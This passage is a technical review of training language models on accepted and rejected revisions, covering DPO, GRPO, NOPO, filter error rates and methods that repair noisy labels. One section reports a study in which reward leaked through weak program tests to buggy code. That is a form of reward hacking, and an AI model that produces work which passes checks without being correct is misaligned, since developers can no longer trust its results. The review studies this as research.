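In Hamdan and Yuret's experiment, the benefit depended on how plausible the wrong answers were. The most useful ones were other options from the same question, such as salt water for a question asking which substance is a compound (table salt). Wrong options from other science questions helped less. Sentence endings from an unrelated benchmark, such as "is playing the piano", still brought accuracy to about 70%, 11 points below the result with options from the same question. Options from other science questions share the exam's style, so they should have worked just as well if the model had only learned how exam writers phrase wrong options.

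Di and colleagues tested plausibility in models that write full solutions. They took models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and trained them further with DPO, always choosing the model's own correct solutions. The rejected solutions were either ordinary wrong samples or the work of their model that writes convincing wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, in percent. (The paper's printed averages are lower because they divide the seven scores by eight.)

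| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO against ordinary wrong samples | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO against convincing wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

Convincing wrong solutions helped all three models, while ordinary wrong solutions hurt them. The gains are only 0.3 to 0.6 points, though, and on Qwen2.5-7B they come entirely from one science benchmark, ARC. Some of the harm from ordinary wrong solutions may not reflect worse reasoning. Two of the models fell to 21.2% on GPQA, a four-option test where guessing would score 25%, which looks more like damaged output than lost knowledge.

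The ordinary samples usually contained obvious logical errors. The convincing ones more often applied a wrong theorem or fact in an otherwise orderly argument, so they differed less from a correct solution. Per-step DPO achieves something similar by cutting a solution off at the pit. The result also weakens the premise that the best negatives are the model's own mistakes, since one Qwen model wrote the convincing solutions for all three models, including Llama.

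Labels need to be accurate when the preferred and rejected answers differ only slightly. Di and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on such pairs without the earlier reinforcement learning. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3% to 27.0% when the rejected solutions didn't have to be wrong, and rose to 34.5% when they did.

### Imitating wrong solutions and successful corrections

The last row of the table suggests that a wrong solution may instead be worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning on long wrong solutions also improved a model. A solution that runs to thousands of words can contain many valid steps, checks and corrected mistakes before the error that makes its answer wrong. Deleting the solution discards these useful parts, and applying a uniform negative weight to it trains the model against them.

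Di and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions lowered the average score for all three models, although it raised Llama's ARC score from 69.8% to 74.5%. That increase fits Tian and colleagues' earlier finding that such training can help on subjects it doesn't cover. The benefit probably depends on the length of the answer. A two-line wrong answer contains little apart from the mistake, and when Qu and colleagues added short incorrect answers to their fine-tuning data, the model got worse. A long answer's overall label is a poor guide to the value of its parts, which is as much a reason not to penalise the whole answer as not to delete it.

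Accepted examples can also teach the wrong habit. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer a question and then try to correct themselves. Models fine-tuned on traces in which the correction succeeded learned to make few edits, so many wrong first answers stayed wrong.

The loss may explain why. If a correction changes 10 tokens out of 200, a model that copies its first answer predicts 95% of the second answer's tokens correctly. The filtered data never includes a wrong answer that was copied, so nothing in training penalizes copying. Kumar and colleagues' alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts and adds a reward for improving between the first and the second. An unchanged wrong answer then gets a lower reward than a corrected one, a comparison missing from the filtered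 data.

### What carries over to revisions judged by principles

Most of the wrong answers in these experiments were replies to the prompt alone. The results therefore support training against original responses, like the dangerous "yes" about bleach and vinegar, more than training against rejected revisions, which are written after a critique.

Near misses should be the most useful negatives here too. A model learns more from an otherwise careful warning with one false sentence about opening a window than from an answer about something else. With per-step DPO, the developer could find that sentence by having the model continue from each point in the answer and scoring the completions with the filter. But a preference model's consistent biases, such as one against short answers, would distort these scores no matter how many completions the developer sampled.

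The advice to skip prompts with no accepted answer also holds for principles, though the cause may differ. In mathematics, such a prompt is usually too hard for the model. With principles, the filter may instead be consistently misjudging the answers.

Diversity matters less to a user who reads one reply than to a mathematician who can check 256. It still matters to a developer who plans another round of self-revision, because the filter can only accept a good revision if the model writes one. This may be the strongest reason to use negatives alongside accepted revisions. To see the difference, the developer would need to track entropy or sample many revisions per prompt, since accuracy on single replies would hardly show it.

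Rejected examples add little on single answers. In Xiong's and Carrino's experiments, GRPO beat the best form of RAFT tested by 0.2 to 1.3 points on four of the five models, and the fifth was the 0.5B model that collapsed. Those gains came with almost perfect labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 revisions, about a quarter of the rejected ones were good text, so a developer would risk training the model against 90 good revisions for an improvement of about a point.

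## How a filter's errors reach the model

In the example of 1,000 revisions, the filter rejects 90 good revisions and accepts 120 bad ones. The effect of these errors on the model depends on the training method.

| Training method | The 90 good revisions it rejected | The 120 bad revisions it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filtering | Deleted | Become more likely |
| Positive weights | Become slightly more likely | Become more likely |
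| Accepted-over-rejected pairs, or KTO | Become less likely | Become more likely |
| Training only against rejected revisions | Become less likely | No direct effect |

Under hard filtering, a false rejection only loses data. The filter discards 15% of the good revisions, but the developer can sample more. Training on pairs uses the rejected revision as the negative example, so the same mistake trains the model against a good answer. A false acceptance does similar harm under both methods, because 19% of the accepted revisions are bad and the model learns to write similar ones.

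### What accepted-over-rejected pairs contain

Suppose the developer pairs accepted and rejected revisions at random, and the filter's errors are independent. The chosen revision is good 81% of the time and the rejected one 24% of the time. Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of pairs with each combination of good and bad revisions.

| Chosen | Rejected | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 61% |
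| Good | Good | 20% |
| Bad | Bad | 14% |
| Bad | Good (reversed pair) | 5% |

The accepted and rejected revisions in the pairs differ in quality by 57 percentage points (81% minus 24%). Hard filtering improves on the unfiltered revisions by only 21 points (81% minus 60%), so pairing produces more contrast from the same filter.

Ties make up 34% of the pairs. When both revisions in a tie are good, training still lowers the rejected one's probability relative to the other's, based on whatever led the filter to reject it, such as length. Counting the reversed pairs as well, 24% of all pairs train the model against good text.

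In practice, both responses in a pair are to the same prompt, and prompts differ in difficulty. The next table uses the same filter but varies how many of the 1,000 revisions are good.

| Good revisions | Accepted ones that are good | Rejected ones that are bad | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 95% | 39% | 3% | 58% |
| 600 | 81% | 76% | 61% | 5% | 34% |
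| 900 | 96% | 34% | 33% | 2% | 65% |

The share of ties changes a great deal, but the ratio of correct to reversed pairs stays the same. Write $s$ for the share of good revisions that the filter accepts (0.85) and $f$ for the share of bad ones that it accepts (0.30). The number of good and bad revisions cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\text{correct pairs}}{\text{reversed pairs}} = \frac{s(1-f)}{f(1-s)} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.70}{0.30 \times 0.15} \approx 13$$

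About 7% of the pairs that aren't ties are therefore reversed, no matter how good the reviser is. A better reviser mainly produces more pairs in which both revisions are good.

### Random errors weaken the signal

A random error has nothing to do with the content of the revision. All DPO pairs have the same scale before training, so swapping the chosen and rejected answers gives exactly the opposite update. If correctly ordered pairs would all give the update $g$, and a random share $\rho$ of them are reversed, the average update is

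$$(1-\rho)g - \rho g = (1-2\rho)g$$

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) gives this formula. A reversal rate of 7% leaves 86% of the signal and doesn't change its direction.

More data can make up for the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a noise-corrected version of DPO on a simplified class of models. Its bound on the error is proportional to $1/(1-2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reversal rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. By this bound, matching clean data takes 1.4 times as many pairs at a reversal rate of 7%, 2.8 times as many at 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

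Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for GRPO. In their simplified model, the share $p$ of bad answers to a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = s - f$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is here the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether bad answers die out or take over. The filter in the example has $J = 0.55$. Its errors would slow the training down, but the model would still end with only good answers. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was above 0 and fell when it was below.

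Hard filtering also benefits from this when the developer repeats the filtering on fresh samples. Each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by $s/f$, or 2.8, so the share of good text would rise from 60% to 81%, then 92%, then 97%. Random errors are therefore a weak argument against either method, provided the filter stays equally accurate and the developer can get more data.

### Systematic errors change what the model learns

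A systematic error depends on something in the text, such as its length, so more data does not average it away.

The identity that relates hard filtering to accepted-over-rejected pairs also holds for the average of any measurable trait $t$. With $a$ for the acceptance rate, and $A$ and $R$ for accepted and rejected revisions,

$$\bar t_A - \bar t_R = \frac{\bar t_A - \bar t}{1-a}$$

The numerator is the shift that hard filtering makes, and the denominator is the rejection rate. Suppose all the revisions average 120 words and the accepted ones average 130.

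| Trait | All revisions | Accepted | Rejected | Shift from hard filtering | Gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that is good | 60% | 81% | 24% | 21 points | 57 points |
| Average length | 120 words | 130 words | 103 words | 10 words | 27 words |

The rejection rate is 0.37, so the gaps in quality and length between accepted and rejected revisions are both 2.7 times the shift from hard filtering. Moving from hard filtering to pairs therefore amplifies the filter's accurate signal about quality and its bias toward length by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to error doesn't improve.

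A round of hard filtering can at most teach the model to write like the accepted revisions, while training on pairs can move it beyond that point. Suppose half of the good revisions are short, and the filter accepts 95% of the long good ones and 75% of the short good ones. This keeps the average acceptance rate for good revisions at 85%, and the filter still accepts 30% of the bad ones. The last column uses Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimum and assumes the reference model writes like the reviser.

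| | Reviser | Hard filtering | Pairs, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 60% | 81% | 97% |
| Short answers among the good ones | 50% | 44% | 14% |

The pairs remove nearly all the bad answers, but also most of the short good ones. At the more common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model gives almost no short good answers, though training normally stops long before reaching that optimum. A developer who looks only at quality would see the pairs as a clear improvement.

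Even when a filter's overall $J$ is positive, systematic errors can make training favour some bad answers over good ones. For example, if the filter accepts 50% of long bad answers but only 40% of short good ones, $J$ for that comparison is −0.10, and training would favour the long bad answers.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observed something similar with naturally occurring errors, using a weak set of program tests and three model families. As the theory predicts for a positive $J$, wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common on average. But an average error rate would not show that, in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on a predictable group of tasks.

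### A reversed pair pulls harder as training goes on

DPO training steps on a reversed pair and a correctly ordered pair have the same scale only at the start, when the margin $m$ in favour of the better answer is zero. The scale is $\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the correctly ordered pair and $\sigma(\beta m)$ for the reversed pair, so the reversed pair's is $e^{\beta m}$ times as large.

| Margin at $\beta = 0.1$ | Correct pair | Reversed pair | Ratio |
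|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

When 7% of similar pairs are reversed, the pulls from correct and reversed pairs balance at a margin of about 26. At that margin, each reversed pair pulls 13 times as hard as a correct one, but correct pairs are 13 times as common. The model then prefers the better answer with a probability of 93%, which equals the share of pairs labeled correctly.

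*ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) proves a general version. If a judge would truly prefer an answer with probability $P$ and a share $\rho$ of the labels are flipped, DPO's optimum assigns that preference a probability of $P + (1-2P)\rho$. A true preference of 90% becomes 74% when a fifth of the labels are flipped. Random flips therefore weaken the model's preferences but don't reverse them.

That result assumes that the model treats similar pairs alike. A large network can also memorise individual pairs, including the reversed ones, and longer training gives it more opportunity to do so. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate was 56.8% after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three.

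*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) shows that a preference pair with flipped labels keeps influencing a DPO model, however strongly the labels contradict the model's own ranking. KTO's updates, by contrast, shrink on answers whose labels strongly contradict the policy.

### When only the confident acceptances helped

Most experiments on wrong labels flip labels at random, but Lin used the errors a filter makes on its own. The model being trained was Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers questions about images, and the filter was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model. Qwen wrote four answers to each of 700 university-level questions from the MMMU benchmark. Gemini scored the answers without seeing the answer key, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each question formed a pair. After validity checks, 230 pairs remained.

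The chosen answer was correct in only 41% of these pairs. Another 12.0% were reversed, and in the remaining pairs, almost half of the total, both answers were wrong. Lin then kept only the pairs whose chosen answer had scored at least 0.9. Of the 121 pairs left, 64% had a correct chosen answer and 4.6% were reversed. Only 17 of the 109 dropped pairs had a correct chosen answer.

The table shows accuracy on 200 other questions, averaged over three training runs.

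| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4 |
| DPO on all pairs | 50.5 |
| DPO on all pairs, ordered by the answer key | 51.2 |
| Robust DPO on all pairs | 52.0 |
| DPO with each pair weighted by the chosen answer's score | 52.4 |
| DPO with a high bar for the chosen answer and a low one for the rejected | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning on confidently accepted answers | 53.1 |
| DPO on the same selection | 54.0 |
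| DPO on the same selection, ordered by the answer key | 54.8 |

Training on every pair made the model slightly worse. Fine-tuning on the confidently accepted answers, which is hard filtering with a strict threshold, gained 1.7 points over the untrained model, and adding the rejected answers gained another 0.9. Choosing which pairs to keep therefore mattered more than the contrast within them. Putting all the pairs in the true order still produced no improvement, so wrong labels were not the whole problem.

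With only 200 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is as large as the difference between DPO on the selected pairs and DPO on all pairs. Comparisons between methods are less noisy than this suggests because they all use the same questions. DPO on the selected pairs also scored higher in all six combinations of three models and two judges, though these results are not independent because they share one test set. Its average change from the untrained models was +1.0 points, compared with −1.4 for DPO on all pairs. On 300 questions from a different benchmark, ScienceQA, the changes were +2.3 and −1.2 points. The ranking of these two methods is fairly credible, but the order of the methods that scored between them is not.

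Lin also measured the cosine between the update from the judge's pairs and the update from correctly ordered pairs, where 1 would mean the same direction. It was 0.29, and the selection raised it to 0.42. Random reversals would shorten the average update without changing its direction, so these low values suggest systematic errors, although a small number of pairs also lowers the cosine.

Scores on the training prompts may not reveal that a filter has failed. Across the six combinations, raw DPO raised accuracy by 3.5 points on the questions used for training but lowered it by 1.4 points on new ones. A filter that works on one kind of prompt can also fail on another. The same judge and model had worked well on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions about images, where accuracy on new questions rose from 65% to 73%.

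### When only the rejections were reliable

In the opposite situation, a check can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, failing a test proves that a program has a bug, but a program that passes two tests may still fail a third. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verification in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They measured it for several filters on answers from two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

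| Filter | Rejections that were right | Acceptances that were wrong | Wrong answers it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programs | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Format and domain checks for logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| The model checking its own mathematics | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

The first two filters reject an answer only when it fails a condition that every correct answer must meet, so the answers they reject are always wrong. The self-check's rejections were nearly always right because its instructions told the model to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer, and to accept it when in doubt.

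Negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) never trains the model to imitate an accepted answer. It samples 16 answers to a prompt and applies the negative preference optimization loss to the rejected ones. It weights the loss by the share of the 16 answers that the filter accepted. If the filter rejected all 16, the weight is 0 and the prompt has no effect. If it rejected 12, the weight is a quarter.

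The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 1, 16 or 512 attempts. A problem counted as solved if an attempt passed its complete set of tests.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 | 16 | 512 | LiveCodeBench, 1 | 16 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO, using accepted and rejected answers | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
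| Both, with accepted answers at a tenth of the weight | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO, using rejected answers only | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

With one attempt, GRPO scored 10 points higher than NOPO on CodeContests and 4 points higher on LiveCodeBench, and NOPO hardly differed from the untrained model. With eight or more attempts, NOPO scored higher on both. About a fifth of the accepted answers were wrong, but training on them still made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. However, it solved fewer problems overall. GRPO also raised the share of accepted CodeContests programs that were wrong, while NOPO lowered it from 20.7% to 16.6%.

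The researchers tested these models on their training problems, although the training used only the public tests. In a separate check, they trained models on CodeContests and tested them on three other sets of programming problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved an average of 23.7%, the GRPO model 23.3% and the NOPO model 29.5%. The gains from rejections therefore carried over to new problems. Xu and colleagues don't report this comparison for one attempt per problem, the setting in which GRPO led.

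NOPO needs a filter that catches a good share of the wrong answers. On mathematics problems, the self-check caught only about one in ten wrong answers, and NOPO scored 0.9 points above GRPO with one model and 0.5 points below it with the other. Long training with mostly negative updates can also make the model's output increasingly random, so the researchers kept the last saved model from before that happened.

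### Which side of the filter to trust

The two papers recommend opposite halves of the data because one filter is more reliable when it rejects an answer and the other when it accepts one. A failed test proves that a program has an error, but passing a few tests is weak evidence that it is correct. Lin's judge could not prove an answer wrong, but answers it scored highly were considerably more likely to be correct. Also requiring a low score for the rejected answer brought no further gain, though the experiment was too small to rule one out.

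The two papers also measured different things. Lin scored one answer per question, while Xu and colleagues found large gains only when the model had many attempts. With one attempt, Xu and colleagues' results also favour training on accepted answers, even imperfect ones. Neither paper gives developers much reason to train on rejections alone if their assistant gives each user one reply.

A filter with fixed error rates can have more reliable rejections or more reliable acceptances, depending on how many of the reviser's revisions are good. In the earlier table, rejections are more reliable than acceptances when few revisions are good, and less reliable when most are. When a capable model revises its own work, most revisions are usually good, so its rejected revisions should be trusted less than rejected attempts at hard programming problems.

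A filter can also reject revisions for several reasons, some more reliable than others. On the bleach and vinegar question, a check for text that still recommends the mixture would almost never reject a good answer, but a low overall score might only mean that the answer was short. A developer who records the reason for each rejection could train against the revisions that failed that check and delete those that merely scored low.

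### Hard prompts and later rounds

False acceptances are concentrated on hard prompts, because acceptances are unreliable when few revisions are good. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people re-check mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had passed, and grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before one passed.

| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that were wrong, according to people | According to a 72-billion-parameter model |
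|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 12.6% |

Sampling until a revision passes the filter therefore fills the training set with wrongly accepted revisions on the prompts where the model most needs help. The model learns to imitate these revisions whether it is trained with hard filtering or on pairs. The last column also gives a reason to be cautious about audits, since a language model that checked the filter's decisions missed about three quarters of the errors that people found.

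Rao and colleagues measured the effect directly by replacing the right answer with 0 for a fifth of the training problems. The model found a solution that matched the false answer in 28.1% of cases with 16 attempts per problem and 4.3% with two. But after four rounds of DPO, accuracy was still higher with 16 attempts (19.1%) than with two (12.7%).

Their alternative, PACE, pairs a failed solution with a correction of it, much like pairing an original response with its revision. When two attempts both fail, the model is given one of them along with the reference answer and writes a correction. PACE keeps the correction only if the model reaches the same answer again from its reasoning, with the final answer removed. With the false answers in the data, PACE reached 20.4%. With clean data it reached 22.2%, compared with 20.7% for DPO with 16 attempts and 17.9% before training. Fine-tuning on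 the corrections alone gave 11.0%. A drop that far below the score before training suggests that something other than the missing contrast went wrong, so the result is weak evidence about hard filtering in general.

Errors can also build up when a developer repeats the process. In iterative DPO, the policy from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next. If the first round made answers too long, the penalty in the second round keeps the model close to that policy instead of the original one. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model and flipped 10% of the labels. Ordinary iterative DPO peaked in the second round and got worse in the third. They avoided the decline by using a weighted average of the models from all earlier rounds as the reference.

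### Repairs and what each one needs to know

Several methods try to undo the filter's errors during training, and each depends on some knowledge that the filter's verdicts alone do not provide.

**Robust DPO** needs the reversal rate. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss of a pair and $\varepsilon$ for the developer's estimate of the rate. The loss from Chowdhury and colleagues is

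$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the estimate is right and the reversals are random, this loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels. The true order appears with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reversed order with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average over both cases, the terms for the wrong order cancel, and the term for the true order has the coefficient $((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.

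Robust DPO gives more weight to pairs that already agree with the policy, which offsets the growing weight of the reversed pairs. It doesn't reduce the weight of a suspicious pair. At a margin of 30 and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO scales the step by 0.05, while robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ scales it by 0.17. The loss on a single pair then has no lower bound, so likelihood displacement remains a risk.

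Label smoothing, an older method, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. At the same settings, it widens a pair's margin only up to 22 and shrinks any margin larger than that. This prevents overconfidence, but the expected loss no longer equals the loss on clean labels.

A developer could estimate $\varepsilon$ by labelling a sample of revisions by hand, measuring $s$ and $f$, and applying the ratio from the start of this section, which gives 0.07 in the example. But the formula doesn't account for ties, and a single rate can't describe a filter that reverses long-over-short pairs more often than others. Liang and colleagues add that the method fully tolerates noise only when $\varepsilon$ is exactly right. On the Reddit summaries, the method beat DPO 52.6% to 49.6% with 40% of the labels flipped but lost 54.4% to 56.8% with 20% flipped.

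Knowing $s$ and $f$ also makes it possible to correct the reward in reinforcement learning. The corrected reward, $(r-f)/(s-f)$, averages 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. In the example, an accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.55. GRPO already standardises rewards, so this correction would not change the weight it gives each answer. Xu and colleagues argue that correction methods have a further problem because $f$ rises as the policy learns to pass the checks, so an estimate from before training goes out of date.

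**Posterior label correction** uses the policy's own opinion to decide which labels are wrong. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compare each pair's margin with the average of recent margins. A margin far above average suggests a correct label, one far below suggests a reversed label, and one near the average suggests a tie. The method turns this evidence into three weights that sum to 1 and uses them to mix three losses:

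$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}} = -q_{\text{clean}} \log \sigma(\beta m) - q_{\text{flip}} \log \sigma(-\beta m) + q_{\text{tie}} \log\left(1 + e^{|\beta m|}\right)$$

The second term trains on the opposite order, and the third keeps the margin small. Training begins with ordinary DPO, because the margins mean little at first, and gradually adds the correction. Removing this gradual start lowered the average win rate over four tests from 59.0% to 48.9%.

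In a test on 80 prompts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using the method with 30% of its labels flipped won 61.9% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the unflipped data, while Robust DPO won 26.9%. The method identifies individual errors only moderately well. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gave a flipped pair more weight for reversal than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

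This method works only if the policy is right more often than not and its mistakes differ from the filter's. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors. In self-revision, the filter is often a model from the same family as the policy. If both favour long answers, a pair that ranks a long bad answer above a short good one will look correct, and the method will reinforce the error.

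ROPO, the method from Liang and colleagues, also relies on the policy's own ranking of the answers. It weakens the update on pairs whose labels strongly contradict that ranking, drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and samples some new answers. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered its win rate on the Reddit summaries only from 79.0% to 75.8%. But it was already 16 points ahead of DPO with no flipped labels, so its lead does not come only from tolerating artificial noise. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reweights pairs using one extra parameter, but a flipped pair keeps some influence under this method too.

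**Separate thresholds** require only that scores roughly rank revisions by their chance of being good. The developer sets a high threshold for chosen revisions and a low one for rejected revisions, and drops everything in between. With the four bleach revisions that scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 would leave one pair, with the full warning chosen and the refusal rejected. The wrongly rejected one-line answer, at 0.4, would be dropped instead of becoming a negative example.

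Requiring a minimum gap between the two scores does not replace a minimum score for the chosen answer. In Lin's data, keeping the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps lowered the share of correct chosen answers from 52% to 47%, while keeping the 40% with the highest chosen scores raised it to 87%. A large gap can mean just that the rejected answer was terrible. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) apply both rules to safety data, requiring a clear difference between the two answers and a chosen answer that is safe in absolute terms. This keeps the model from learning to prefer a slightly less harmful answer to a more harmful one.

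Dropping revisions with middling scores works well against random errors, which usually occur near the threshold. It doesn't remove confident mistakes. If the filter scored the one-line answer 0.1, that answer would still be used as a negative example, and a stricter cutoff could raise the share of such mistakes among the remaining rejections.

With **deliberate errors**, the developer doesn't have to judge which answers are bad. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) had models insert factual mistakes, faulty logic or invented details into good answers, then used the damaged versions as negative examples for KTO. A 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests rose from 64.3% to 70.2%, compared with 65.7% for training on ordinary sampled answers. The developer needs good answers to start from and a model that can reliably damage them. In a self-revision pipeline, the accepted revisions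 could supply the good answers, and the filter's rejections would then not be used in training.
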